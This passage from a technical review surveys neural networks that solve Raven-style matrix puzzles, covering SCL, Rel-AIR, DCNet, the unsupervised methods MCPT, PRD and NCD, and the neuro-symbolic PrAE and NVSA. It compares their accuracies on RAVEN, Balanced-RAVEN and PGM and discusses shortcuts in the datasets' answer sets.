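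SRAN's accuracy is well below the human score of 84.4%, while SCL's 95.0% is above it. Neither comparison is exact, because the human score comes from students who answered problems from the original RAVEN. Wu and colleagues print this score next to the Balanced-RAVEN results, with a footnote on its origin. People might do better on the balanced problems, because each rule they find eliminates more answers. They might do worse if some of the students had noticed that one answer in the original problems resembled all the others.

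### RAVEN-FAIR

In 2021 Benny, Pekar and Wolf, who developed MRNet, published another corrected version, RAVEN-FAIR. Like Balanced-RAVEN, it differs from the original only in its answer sets. A context-blind ResNet still reached 17.2% on it, compared with 12.5% on Balanced-RAVEN. If the blind network identifies the correct answer to some problems and picks at random on the rest, 17.2% corresponds to identifying about 5% of the answers, and its 71.9% on the original RAVEN corresponds to about 68%.

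Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend Balanced-RAVEN over RAVEN-FAIR because of these remaining clues, and in 2024 they used Balanced-RAVEN's method of generating answers for their own datasets. The clues do not seem to have helped MRNet much, since it scored 86.8% on RAVEN-FAIR and, in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's 2024 comparison, averaged 86.7% on Balanced-RAVEN.

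## Small networks with shared parts, 2020 to 2021

SCL had the highest published score on Balanced-RAVEN in 2020 and is one of the smallest networks in the field, with 137,286 adjustable weights. It applies two small networks repeatedly to different pieces of the same problem. Rel-Base, Rel-AIR and DCNet, which date from 2020 and 2021, also reuse weights, but less extensively.

### How SCL scores an answer

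SCL fills the gap in the grid with each of the eight candidates in turn and scores each completed grid separately. For one completed grid, it takes five steps:

1. A convolutional network with four layers turns each of the nine panels into an embedding of 80 numbers.
2. SCL splits these into ten groups of eight. A small MLP, the attribute network, processes every group with the same weights and returns eight new numbers for each, so the panel again has 80.
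3. Another pair of layers adds a correction that can depend on all 80 numbers. It can capture properties of the whole panel, such as how many objects it contains.
4. SCL lists the first number of all nine panels, then the second number of all nine, and so on. This gives 80 lists of nine numbers. A second small MLP, the relation network, turns every list into five numbers, again with the same weights.
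5. A final MLP turns the resulting 400 numbers into a score.

A softmax then converts the eight scores into probabilities. Wu and colleagues call the splitting, sharing and merging a scattering transformation. They intended each group in step 2 to describe one object and each list in step 4 to follow one attribute across the grid, but no labels force SCL to divide the numbers this way.

The worked problem from the first section shows what the relation network might receive. Suppose one of the 80 numbers is the number of shapes and another is the number of sides. With five squares in the gap, the two lists are:

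- Number of shapes: 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5
- Number of sides: 4, 3, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 5, 4

The relation network could identify a progression in the first list and a distribution of three values in the second. With seven squares in the gap, the first list would end in 7 and break the progression, while the second would stay the same. Because each list covers all nine panels, the relation network can also check rules such as XOR, which cannot be checked by comparing two panels.

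### Why sharing favours general rules

The same relation network processes the lists for colour, size and type, with no input indicating which is which. If it learned progression only as "the colour gets darker", it would do poorly on the size lists, and training would adjust the same weights to correct this. Wu and colleagues argue that this pushes the network towards a form of progression that applies to any attribute. Similarly, the attribute network has to extract size from both left and right objects.

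Sharing also gives each part many more examples to learn from. For a single matrix problem, the relation network processes 640 lists, 80 for each candidate answer.

Based on the published dimensions, the attribute network has 2,184 weights and the relation network has 2,885, together less than 4% of SCL's total. Using a separate copy for every group and every list would raise that total to about 385,000. Wu and colleagues tested a version without sharing, and it scored 12.3% on Balanced-RAVEN, no better than guessing.

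The version without sharing could represent any solution that SCL finds, because its copies could all end up with the same weights. Its failure must therefore have come from training. The result is strong evidence that sharing helps a network of this design learn from 42,000 problems. It is weaker evidence for the argument about general rules, because a network that learns nothing can't show whether separate copies would learn narrower rules.

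The number of groups in step 2 matters almost as much. Accuracy was 12.4% with one group, 34.5% with four, 95.0% with ten and 88.2% with 16. On the Center configuration, where only three attributes vary, accuracy was 57.3% when the attribute network had four outputs, 43.2% with eight and 100% with 80. Wu and colleagues suggest that more outputs give the network more chances to find the right attributes during training.

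### SCL's accuracy and the reruns

The table shows SCL's accuracy on Balanced-RAVEN. For the second column, Małkiński and Mańdziuk retrained SCL in 2020 and averaged four runs. For the last column, Wu and colleagues trained a separate network on each configuration, with 6,000 problems instead of 42,000.

| Configuration | Original, trained on all | Rerun, trained on all | Original, trained on one |
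|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.0% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Center | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 2x2Grid | 96.2% | 80.3% | 72.4% |
| 3x3Grid | 89.5% | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| Left-Right | 97.9% | 83.9% | 99.5% |
| Up-Down | 97.1% | 84.4% | 99.4% |
| Out-InCenter | 97.6% | 87.3% | 98.6% |
| Out-InGrid | 87.7% | 69.8% | 64.2% |

Training on all configurations together raised accuracy by 23 to 25 points on the three configurations with grids and lowered it slightly on the other four.

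The rerun may have been too short, since Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained SCL for at most 100 passes through the data, while Wu and colleagues trained it for 300. SCL did score higher within 100 passes, reaching 95.9%, when Małkiński and Mańdziuk added detailed rule labels.

Wu and colleagues reported 88.9% in PGM's neutral regime, and the rerun, with at most 50 passes, reached 85.6%. Wu and colleagues called their result the state of the art, comparing it with the two-stream LEN's 70.3% but leaving out MLRN, which reached 98.0% in the same year.

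### What SCL learned

RAVEN's files list the true attributes of every object, so Wu and colleagues could look for them inside the trained network. For each attribute of each object, they searched for the part of SCL's output that best predicted the true value through a linear formula. One number tracked size closely:

*y* ≈ 5 − 2.5 × size

For objects of size 0, 1, 2 and 3, it was about 4.8, 2.2, 0.0 and −3.0. Solving the formula for size and rounding gives the correct value in each case.

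Across all the attributes tested, this method recovered 99.4% of the values on Center and 96.6% on Up-Down, but only 85.8% on 2x2Grid, 80.5% on Out-InGrid and 79.8% on 3x3Grid. SCL solved more of the problems in each grid configuration than one might expect from these figures. It may represent some attributes there in a form that a linear formula can't recover, or it may often find the answer without encoding every attribute.

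When Wu and colleagues trained SCL on Left-Right alone, the errors in recovering attributes fell as accuracy rose. They take this as evidence that SCL generalises because it has learned the attributes. But both measures would improve during any successful training, so the correlation can't establish the cause.

They also examined the relation network's output with t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a plane, with similar lists close together. For Left-Right problems, the points formed clusters that each contained a single rule, with very little overlap. The clusters were also well separated for the other configurations without grids, but less so for the three with grids. Because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, tests on new problems are better evidence that SCL learned general rules.

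In one such test, Wu and colleagues removed a pair such as "progression in colour" from the training problems and included it in every test problem. The training problems still included progressions in other attributes and other rules on colour. They held out nine pairs, one at a time, and the table shows the test accuracy for each.

| Held-out rule | Attribute | CoPINet | SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
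| Constant | Type | 21.7% | 90.2% |
| Constant | Size | 39.5% | 92.1% |
| Constant | Colour | 37.0% | 83.8% |
| Progression | Type | 33.6% | 90.1% |
| Progression | Size | 42.9% | 90.3% |
| Progression | Colour | 40.8% | 93.3% |
| Distribution of three | Type | 32.9% | 85.4% |
| Distribution of three | Size | 34.1% | 92.0% |
| Distribution of three | Colour | 29.8% | 92.5% |
| Average | | 34.7% | 90.0% |

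CoPINet was already weak on familiar pairs, scoring about 49% on the validation problems, so the drop from validation to test is a fairer comparison. The drop was 14.6 points for CoPINet and about 2 points for SCL.

A network could do well on this test without applying the new pair, because the other rules in the problem eliminate many answers. Suppose the answer sets follow the simple tree from the previous section. In a Center problem, a network that finds every rule except the new one has two candidates left and guesses correctly half the time. In a Left-Right problem, the tree changes only three of the six attributes, so the new rule matters in about half the problems and the same network would score about 75%. SCL scored 90.0%, above both figures, so SCL probably did apply many of the new pairs, but its margin over these figures is much smaller than its margin over the 12.5% expected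 from random guessing. On PGM's held-out triples, where most problems have no second rule to narrow the answers, SCL scored 27.0% in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's rerun.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of rules per object from one to three and let the remaining attributes change at random. In each of the four configurations without grids, they trained SCL on one number of rules and tested it on the other two. Its accuracy fell by about one point at most in 22 of these 24 tests. Both exceptions were on Out-InCenter, with a network that had trained on three rules per object and so had never needed to ignore an attribute. It scored 99.2% on puzzles with three rules per object, 90.4% with two and 77.9% with one.

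### Rel-Base and Rel-AIR

Spratley, Ehinger and Miller published Rel-Base and Rel-AIR in 2020. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey, both models compute an embedding for each panel and then combine the nine embeddings of a completed grid with a one-dimensional convolution.

A one-dimensional convolution slides a small set of weights along a list. Given a stack of nine embeddings, it can combine the nine panels' values at one position, along with a few neighbouring values, then repeat the calculation at the next. Like SCL's relation network, it uses the same weights to compare the panels on many different features. It requires much less computation than WReN's relation network, which processes 81 pairs.

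Rel-Base scored 91.7% on RAVEN and 85.5% in PGM's neutral regime, almost the same as SCL's rerun. It scored 22.1% in the extrapolation regime, compared with 17.2% for WReN.

Rel-AIR first separates each panel into objects using Attend-Infer-Repeat (AIR). At each step, AIR's network predicts whether the panel contains another object and, if so, its appearance, position and scale. A second network redraws the panel from these predictions. Training rewards accurate redrawings and penalizes each object used, so the network learns to use no more objects than the redrawing requires.

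*Attend, Infer, Repeat* (Eslami, Heess and colleagues, 2016) trained a model called AIR on 60,000 images that each contained zero, one or two handwritten digits. AIR learned to count and locate the digits without labels. It had three steps, enough to describe up to three objects per image, but learned never to use the third.

Rel-AIR computes each panel's embedding from the separated objects. It scored 94.1% on RAVEN, 2.4 points higher than Rel-Base. The improvement was largest on 2x2Grid (6.5 points) and Left-Right (5.2 points). On 3x3Grid, where a panel can contain up to nine objects, it was only 0.2 points.

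These scores are for the original RAVEN. The survey lists no Rel-AIR score on Balanced-RAVEN or PGM, but Rel-AIR probably does not depend heavily on clues in the answer panels, since the closely related Rel-Base did almost as well on Balanced-RAVEN.

### DCNet

Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2022), in *Effective Abstract Reasoning with Dual-Contrast Network*, built DCNet around two comparisons. The network compares the completed third row with the first two, then compares the candidates with one another.

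Filling the gap with each candidate gives eight versions of the third row, which makes ten rows in total. A small convolutional network *f* turns each row of three panels into a set of features. For each version *r*ⱼ of the third row, the rule contrast module subtracts the average of the two complete rows:

*g*(*r*ⱼ) = *f*(*r*ⱼ) − ½( *f*(*r*₁) + *f*(*r*₂) )

If features of this kind describe the rules in a row, the difference should be small for the correct answer. The choice contrast module then subtracts what the eight candidates have in common:

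*h*(*r*ⱼ) = *g*(*r*ⱼ) − φ( average of *g* over the eight candidates )

Here φ is a convolutional layer with normalisation. DCNet processes the columns with the same weights, adds the results for rows and columns, and computes a score with a two-layer MLP. It learns only from the correct answers.

DCNet scored 93.6% on RAVEN and 68.6% in PGM's neutral regime. Zhuo and Kankanhalli also removed each module in turn:

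| Version | RAVEN | PGM, neutral regime |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.6% | 68.6% |
| Without rule contrast | 92.7% | 63.5% |
| Without choice contrast | 36.5% | 57.8% |

They attribute the 57-point drop on RAVEN to its similar answer choices, which make it hard to pick one without comparing them. RAVEN's flawed answer sets could also explain this drop, as well as the similar drop in CoPINet when its contrast module is removed.

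The formulas give a further reason for suspicion, because the rule contrast module subtracts the same quantity from all eight candidates. If φ left its input unchanged, the choice contrast module would cancel that subtraction exactly, and *h*(*r*ⱼ) would be *f*(*r*ⱼ) minus the average of *f* over the eight candidates. The first two rows would then have no effect on the result. φ can learn to preserve some of their influence, but this seems to matter little on RAVEN, where removing the rule contrast module lowered accuracy by less than one point.

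Zhuo and Kankanhalli did not test DCNet on Balanced-RAVEN, though doing so could have settled the question. DCNet's PGM scores are more reliable and much less impressive. It was only half a point ahead of LEN in the neutral regime, and it scored 59.7% on interpolation and 17.8% on extrapolation.

### Size and accuracy

For their survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk counted the weights in the published code of most of these networks. The table lists these counts beside the accuracies. MRNet's score on Balanced-RAVEN comes from their later comparison. A dash means no score is available.

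| Network | Weights | RAVEN | Balanced-RAVEN | PGM, neutral regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 137,286 | 91.6% | 95.0% | 88.9% |
| LSTM | 143,960 | 13.1% | 18.9% | 35.8% |
| CNN | 299,400 | 37.0% | – | 33.0% |
| WReN | 1,216,173 | 14.7% | 23.8% | 62.6% |
| Rel-Base | 1,226,673 | 91.7% | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| CoPINet | 1,685,949 | 91.4% | 46.1% | 56.4% |
| Rel-AIR | 1,948,644 | 94.1% | – | – |
| LEN | 5,520,673 | 72.9% | 41.4% | 68.1% |
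| DCNet | 5,833,025 | 93.6% | – | 68.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 11,499,430 | 53.4% | 40.3% | – |
| MRNet | 19,531,841 | 84.0% | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| SRAN | 44,030,217 | – | 60.8% | 71.3% |

Małkiński and Mańdziuk conclude that matrix problems do not require large image networks and that efficient weight sharing is crucial. SCL and Rel-Base support the first claim. The second is harder to establish, because the networks also differ in how they compare panels, how long they were trained and what they were trained to predict.

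Small size alone does not help. The LSTM is almost as small as SCL but did little better than chance on Balanced-RAVEN. WReN and Rel-Base differ by only 10,500 weights but score 67 points apart on Balanced-RAVEN.

The smallest network is not always the most accurate. MRNet has 142 times as many weights as SCL and beat it in PGM's neutral regime. On Balanced-RAVEN, SCL leads only with its original score of 95.0%, since both Rel-Base and MRNet beat it under the common set-up of 2024.

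A fair test of network size would change the number of weights but not the design or training. The closest case is HriNet, whose accuracy was 13 points lower with smaller image networks. The smaller version was also trained differently, but the drop suggests that more weights can help some designs.

The number of weights is also a poor measure of how much computation a model needs. SCL stores one copy of its relation network but runs it 640 times for every problem.

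## Training-set size, extra labels and learning without answers, 2018 to 2021

Some of the networks described so far trained on 1.2 million problems and others on 42,000. Many learned only from the correct answers, while others also received the rules of each problem. Three methods, MCPT, PRD and NCD, used no correct answers in training.

The table shows what the main models learned from. PGM scores are for the neutral regime, and a dash means no figure is available.

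| Model | Dataset | Training problems | Labels and other help | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | PGM | 1.2 million | Answers | 62.6% |
| WReN | PGM | 1.2 million | Answers, rules | 76.9% |
| LEN with teacher | PGM | 1.2 million | Answers, problems sorted by rule | 79.8% |
| ARNe | PGM | 1.2 million | Answers, rules | 88.2% |
| MLRN | PGM | 1.2 million | Answers | 98.0% |
| ResNet-18 with DRT | RAVEN | 42,000 | Answers, panel structure | 59.6% |
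| ResNet-50 | RAVEN | 42,000 | Answers, pre-training on photographs | 86.3% |
| CoPINet | Balanced-RAVEN | 42,000 | Answers | 46.1% |
| SCL | Balanced-RAVEN | 42,000 | Answers | 95.0% |
| SCL, contrastive | Balanced-RAVEN | 42,000 | Answers, rules, altered copies of problems | 96.8% |
| MCPT | RAVEN | 42,000 | No answers, pre-training on photographs | 28.5% |
| PRD | Balanced-RAVEN | 56,000 | No answers | 55.9% |
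| NCD | Balanced-RAVEN | – | No answers | 48.2% |

### Training on fewer problems

Zhang and colleagues trained CoPINet on progressively smaller subsets of RAVEN and PGM, and tested it on the full test sets each time. At each step, they cut the RAVEN subset to half its previous size and the PGM subset to a quarter.

| RAVEN problems | Accuracy | PGM problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 91.4% | 1,200,000 | 56.4% |
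| 21,000 | 86.4% | 300,000 | 43.9% |
| 10,500 | 80.9% | 75,000 | 32.4% |
| 5,250 | 74.5% | 18,750 | 22.1% |
| 2,625 | 65.6% | 4,688 | 18.4% |
| 1,316 | 57.7% | 1,172 | 15.5% |
| 658 | 44.5% | 293 | 14.7% |

CoPINet still scored above the students' 84.4% when trained on half of RAVEN. But it can find most of RAVEN's answers from the answer choices alone, without the grid, so these figures may mainly measure how many examples it needs to learn that shortcut.

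The PGM figures are better evidence but much less impressive. Trained on 18,750 PGM problems, CoPINet did no better than the context-blind ResNet, which scored 22.4% after training on the full set. Interpolating between the nearest training-set sizes suggests that CoPINet would score about 28% with 42,000 PGM problems, compared with 91.4% with the same number of RAVEN problems.

The last doubling of the RAVEN training set added 5 points to CoPINet's accuracy, the smallest gain of any step. On PGM, the last increase added 12.5 points, the largest gain, so CoPINet would probably have improved further with more than 1.2 million training problems.

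In their survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk plot similar results from Zhuo and Kankanhalli, who trained two models on repeatedly halved versions of both datasets. They conclude that accuracy falls rapidly as the training set shrinks.

### ARNe and the enlarged RAVEN

ARNe's accuracy rose more abruptly with training-set size. It went from 19.7% to 92.2% when Hahne and colleagues made RAVEN five times larger, although the answer-set flaw may have inflated the second figure. On PGM, ARNe scored about 57% with 20% of the training set and 87.6% with 35%, or 420,000 problems. Training on the remaining 780,000 problems as well added less than one percentage point.

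The 87.6% also depended on tuning. Hahne and colleagues tried four settings with 35% of the data, varying the amount of dropout and whether a marker separated the context panels from the candidate. One setting reached 87.6%, and the other three scored between 78.3% and 84.4%.

How much training data a network needs depends heavily on its design. SCL averaged 85.4% on single configurations of Balanced-RAVEN with only 6,000 training problems for each.

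### Sparse rule labels

PGM's rule labels list objects, attributes and relations separately, so problems with different rules can have the same label. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the example of a problem with the triples [OR, shape, type] and [AND, line, colour], whose label marks shape, line, type, colour, OR and AND. A problem with [AND, shape, type] and [OR, line, colour] has the same label.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk proposed a sparse encoding with one yes-or-no value for each complete rule. The example then has two positive values, one for each of its triples. For PGM, the code has 50 values, one for each combination of two objects, five attributes and five relations, though only 29 of these combinations occur in the dataset. For Balanced-RAVEN, four rules and five attributes give 20 combinations, or 19 without arithmetic on type, which makes little sense. A panel can have two components,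 so the code needs 38 values.

The researchers trained three networks on Balanced-RAVEN with both kinds of label and with the contrastive method described below. The table shows averages over four runs. HriNet is the earlier version of SRAN, here used with smaller image networks.

| Training | SCL | HriNet | CoPINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 82.8% | 50.6% | 44.8% |
| Answers and original rule labels | 86.9% | 51.6% | 32.2% |
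| Answers and sparse rule labels | 95.9% | 57.0% | 46.8% |
| Contrastive, with sparse labels | 95.7% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Contrastive, with sparse labels and augmentation | 96.8% | 65.7% | 58.0% |

The original labels lowered CoPINet's accuracy by more than 12 points, while the sparse labels did not lower the accuracy of any network. The sparse labels raised SCL's accuracy by 13 points and HriNet's by about 6. CoPINet's gain of 2 points is too small to distinguish from the variation between its runs.

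The sparse format mattered less on PGM, where most problems have only one rule. Both kinds of label raised SCL's accuracy in the neutral regime from 85.6% to 87.1%. The original labels gave much higher accuracy on held-out attribute pairs (79.6% against 63.6%), but the sparse labels gave higher accuracy on held-out triples (30.8% against 23.0%).

### Contrastive training and augmentation

Contrastive training teaches a network which examples belong together. In the version by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, called multi-label contrastive learning, the network fills the gap in each grid with every candidate and computes an embedding of each completed grid. Two correctly completed grids form a positive pair if their problems share at least one rule, such as a progression in size. For each positive pair *i* and *j*, training minimises

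−log( exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₖ / τ) )

Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of grid *i*, scaled to length one, and the product *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ measures how similar two embeddings are. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The sum runs over the other grids in the batch, including the wrongly completed ones. Training therefore makes grids that share a rule more similar to each other than to the rest.

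The network also learns to predict the sparse rule labels. The researchers then freeze its weights and train a single linear layer on the correct answers to score the candidates.

Every part of the method contributed to SCL's accuracy, which fell to 35.3% without the rule labels, to 46.7% without the contrastive objective and to 58.0% without the wrongly completed grids. The loose definition of a positive pair may explain why the contrastive objective does so badly alone. Every panel of a Center problem has one object in the middle, so the number and position of objects are always constant. Any two Center problems therefore count as a positive pair, even if their other rules are completely different.

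Augmentation creates new training examples by altering existing ones. Małkiński and Mańdziuk flipped or rotated the panels, shifted them so that whatever left one side reappeared on the other, or cut them into a grid and rearranged the pieces. They changed all the panels of a problem in the same way to preserve its rules and correct answer.

With contrastive training and augmentation, accuracy on Balanced-RAVEN rose from 60.8% to 73.3% for SRAN and from 95.0% to 96.8% for SCL. Other groups had published the lower scores, for networks trained on answers alone. SCL's 95.0% was also the best of five runs, whereas 96.8% is an average.

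The contrastive objective seems to have contributed little to these gains. SCL and HriNet did about as well with ordinary training and the same sparse labels. Augmentation then added 9.5 points for HriNet, so SRAN's improvement probably came mostly from the labels and augmentation. The exception was CoPINet, whose accuracy rose by 10 points with contrastive training over ordinary training with sparse labels. Małkiński and Mańdziuk suggest that the objective reinforces the comparisons that CoPINet's contrast modules already make.

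On PGM, contrastive training with augmentation raised SCL's interpolation score from 55.8% to 70.9% but lowered its neutral score from 85.6% to 71.1%. Some of the drop may be due to freezing the network's weights before it learned to choose answers.

In 2020, Kim, Shin and colleagues developed another contrastive method, which shuffles a problem's context panels to create an example that lacks the problem's rules. According to the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, the method raised CoPINet's accuracy on RAVEN from 91.4% to 93.7%, but the answer-set flaw makes this gain hard to interpret.

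### Pre-training on photographs

Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Neural Networks*, tested whether networks do better on RAVEN if they are first trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.6% to 86.3% and reduced the number of passes it needed through the RAVEN data from 30 to 12. ResNet-101 gained 34 percentage points, but ResNet-18 lost almost one.

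Features learned from photographs can thus help a network with simple line drawings, but may not help it reason. The networks could compare the answer choices, so pre-training may just have made RAVEN's shortcut easier to learn.

### Learning without the correct answers

The same paper introduced Multi-label Classification with Pseudo Target (MCPT), which learns from unsolved problems. Like DCNet, it works with the two complete rows and eight versions of the third, one for each candidate answer. MCPT labels the two complete rows 1 and the other eight 0, then trains a network to predict each row's label from that row alone. After training, it chooses the candidate whose row scores highest.

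One of the eight zeros is wrong, because the row with the correct answer follows the rules too, but the method can still work. Suppose the network's prediction depends only on whether a row follows the rules. The three correct rows then get the same prediction, and because two are labelled 1 and one is labelled 0, the best value is ⅔. The best prediction for the other seven rows is 0, so the correct candidate gets the highest score of the eight.

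MCPT reached only 28.5% on RAVEN. Judging rows separately is a serious limitation because some rules are visible only when one compares rows. For example, if the first two rows each contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon in some order, a third row with a triangle, a pentagon and a hexagon is wrong, but one can't see the mistake by looking at that row alone.

The answer-set flaw probably didn't inflate this score, because MCPT can't compare the candidates. It may even have made the task harder. Before training on the pseudo-labels, the network scored 5.2%, well below the 12.5% expected by chance. At that stage it rated the candidates essentially arbitrarily, which tends to favour an unusual panel, while the correct answer in RAVEN is the one that most resembles the others.

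*Pairwise Relations Discriminator for Unsupervised Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Quek, Wang and Jamnik, 2020) trains a model, the PRD, to tell whether two rows follow the same rules. The first two rows of a problem serve as a matching pair. A mismatched pair combines one of them with a row from another problem or a row of shuffled panels from the same problem. ResNet-18 turns each row into a list of numbers, and a small MLP computes a similarity score from the differences between the two lists.

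To solve a problem, PRD completes the third row with each candidate, compares it with both rows above and picks the candidate with the highest average similarity. It scored 55.9% on Balanced-RAVEN, almost 10 percentage points more than CoPINet, which was trained with the correct answers. However, PRD trained on more problems, because Quek and colleagues added the validation set to the training set. PRD's accuracy ranged from 73.1% on Center to 35.3% on 3x3Grid.

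On the original RAVEN, PRD scored 50.7%. Quek and colleagues take its higher score on Balanced-RAVEN as proof that PRD doesn't use the shortcut. The comparison alone is weak evidence, since balanced answer sets also make guessing easier for a model that has found only some of the rules. But PRD scores each candidate separately, so it cannot directly count the values they share.

*Unsupervised Abstract Reasoning for Raven's Problem Matrices* (Zhuo, Huang and Kankanhalli, 2021) develops MCPT into Noisy Contrast and Decentralization (NCD). During training, NCD replaces some candidates with panels from other problems, which sometimes removes the correct answer and its wrong label. Replacing three of the eight candidates at random removes the wrong label in 37.5% of cases. NCD also subtracts the average features of the first two rows from every row, so the resulting features show how each row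 differs from the rows known to be correct.

NCD scored 37.0% on RAVEN and 48.2% on Balanced-RAVEN. In PGM's neutral regime it scored 47.6%, less than WReN trained with answer labels. In the extrapolation regime it scored 24.9%, which is only about 12 points above chance but was the highest score in the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, above every network trained on correct answers.

All three methods depend on knowledge supplied by their designers, especially that the rows of a matrix share the same rules. *A Critical Analysis of Unsupervised Learning*, by Omari, Mckay and colleagues, describes the approach of Zhuo and colleagues as semi-supervised because the noisy labels still guide the network. MCPT's network had also learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. It is therefore more accurate to say that these methods learn without answer labels than that they learn without supervision.

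### The comparison with human learning

People can grasp the rules after a few examples, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk acknowledge that this contrast is a reason to doubt whether the networks' scores measure intelligence. Zhang and colleagues object that researchers have turned a test of transfer into a learning task, contrary to its original purpose.

One reply is that people have a lifetime of visual experience. Zhuo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people solve matrices by transferring skills they already have, such as recognising shapes, positions and numbers and relating them logically. This is more plausible than Zhuo and Kankanhalli's 2020 claim that people solve them without any experience. An adult who has never seen a matrix has still spent years counting and comparing things, whereas a network with random initial weights has to learn these skills from the puzzles.

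Some of the evidence supports this reply. WReN learned quickly when it was given the panels' true properties, which suggests that networks need much of their training data to learn to see. The improvement from ImageNet pre-training suggests the same, although the flaw in RAVEN makes it less convincing.

But a lack of visual experience can't fully explain why networks apply what they learn so narrowly. MLRN was trained on 1.2 million problems containing a great many shapes, yet it failed on unfamiliar sizes and shades. More puzzles of the same kind probably wouldn't help. The variety of human experience may matter more than its amount, since people encounter "larger" and "darker" in many different settings.

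A closer comparison would train a network broadly on other things and then on only a handful of matrices. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that hardly anyone had measured this kind of transfer. The ImageNet experiment was only a partial test, because the networks still trained on 42,000 solved matrices after training on photographs.

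## Networks with symbolic rules or separate object representations, 2021 to 2025

From 2021 on, several groups built more structure into their models. Some combined an image network with a reasoning program that had ready-made rules. Others let the network learn the rules but made it divide each panel into separate objects.

### PrAE

Zhang (2021), in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, describes PrAE, a solver from the group behind RAVEN. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits the observations, here the rule behind the rows. An image network first estimates the probability of each type, size and colour for every object in a panel. A symbolic program then picks the best-fitting rule from a list and applies it to the third row to generate a description of the missing panel. Unlike RAVEN's own symbolic solver, which needed the true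 attributes, PrAE has to extract them from the pictures.

In the worked problem from the first section, the first two rows have 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 shapes, and the third starts with 3 and 4. Suppose the network is certain about the number of shapes in every panel except the last one in row 2, where it assigns a probability of 0.8 to four shapes and 0.2 to five.

| Rule | Row 1 obeys it | Row 2 obeys it | Both rows | Prediction for row 3 |
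|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression by one | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Addition | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The program picks the progression and predicts five shapes. If the network were also unsure about the second panel of row 3, giving four shapes a probability of 0.9 and five shapes 0.1, the program would predict five shapes with probability 0.9 and six with 0.1. PrAE repeats this for each attribute and chooses the answer panel closest to its predictions. It compares each answer panel with the predictions separately, so it cannot use RAVEN's shortcut of counting the values that the answer panels share.

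PrAE learns to recognise the attributes from correct answers and rule labels, without attribute labels. It picks rules at random according to their estimated probabilities, and the REINFORCE algorithm makes picks that lead to correct answers more likely.

Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, retrained PrAE five times and measured average accuracies of 60.3% on RAVEN and 71.1% on Balanced-RAVEN. Most of the errors came from the image network. On RAVEN's 3x3Grid configuration, PrAE solved 30.5% of the problems from the pictures, but its reasoning program solved 94.2% when given the true attributes.

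### Binding attributes together

Hersche and colleagues developed the neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA), a successor to PrAE. NVSA represents symbols as long vectors and combines them with a few fixed operations.

NVSA binds the features of each object by multiplying their vectors entry by entry, then adds up the resulting object vectors. If it only added the feature vectors, a panel with a black square and a white triangle would have the same vector as a panel with a white square and a black triangle.

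| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| Black | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| White | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Square | 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Triangle | −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Black × square | 1, 1, −1, 1 |
| White × triangle | −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum for the panel | 0, 2, 0, 2 |

To check whether the panel contains an object, multiply the panel's vector by the object's vector, entry by entry, and add up the results. The sum is 4 for the black square and the white triangle, but 0 for the white square and the black triangle. Binding is also reversible, since multiplying the vector for the black square by the vector for black gives back the vector for square.

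The example's vectors have only four entries, so they must be chosen carefully. NVSA uses vectors with 512 random entries, so any two unrelated vectors almost certainly have a match close to zero. It also rounds each entry of the sum to 1 or −1, which the example omits. Each of the 5 types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions has its own fixed vector, and combining them gives 6,600 possible objects. A ResNet-18 learns to turn each panel into a vector close to the sum for its objects. NVSA then compares this vector with all 6,600 possibilities to get the attribute probabilities.

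### How NVSA avoids the exhaustive search

For reasoning, NVSA uses a different kind of vector, and binding two of these vectors adds the numbers they represent. Each vector has four blocks of 256 entries, and each block is all 0 except for a single 1. Binding adds the places of the 1s in corresponding blocks, starting again from zero after 255. For example, if a block has its 1 in place 7 for the value one, it has it in place 14 for two and place 21 for three. Binding two and three gives place 35, which represents five. The four blocks use different random places so that accidental matches are rare.

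To check whether a row follows addition, NVSA binds the first two panels and compares the result with the third. It represents an uncertain panel as a weighted sum of the vectors for its possible values, so one operation covers them all. In the PrAE example, the last panel of row 2 becomes 0.8 times the vector for four plus 0.2 times the vector for five. Binding the other two panels gives the vector for five, and its similarity to the last panel's vector is about 0.2, the same as the earlier probability.

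For the distribution-of-three rule, NVSA binds all three panels of a row. The order does not affect the result, so two rows with the same three values give the same vector.

The saving is greatest for position. A 3×3 grid has 511 possible arrangements of objects, since each of its nine places is either empty or occupied and at least one must be occupied. A program that lists every way a distribution of three can occur among them has to consider more than 260 million cases. NVSA needs only a few bindings and a comparison with 511 vectors. PrAE skips part of the search to save time, which lowers its accuracy.

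Hersche and colleagues gave three reasoning programs the true attributes and measured how long each took to solve 2,000 RAVEN problems on ordinary processors.

| Program | 2x2Grid | 3x3Grid | Out-InGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | 94.7%, 1 minute | 94.2%, 648 minutes | 95.7%, 1.4 minutes |
| PrAE with the full search | 98.8%, 1.1 minutes | 97.5%, 15,409 minutes | 99.2%, 2.2 minutes |
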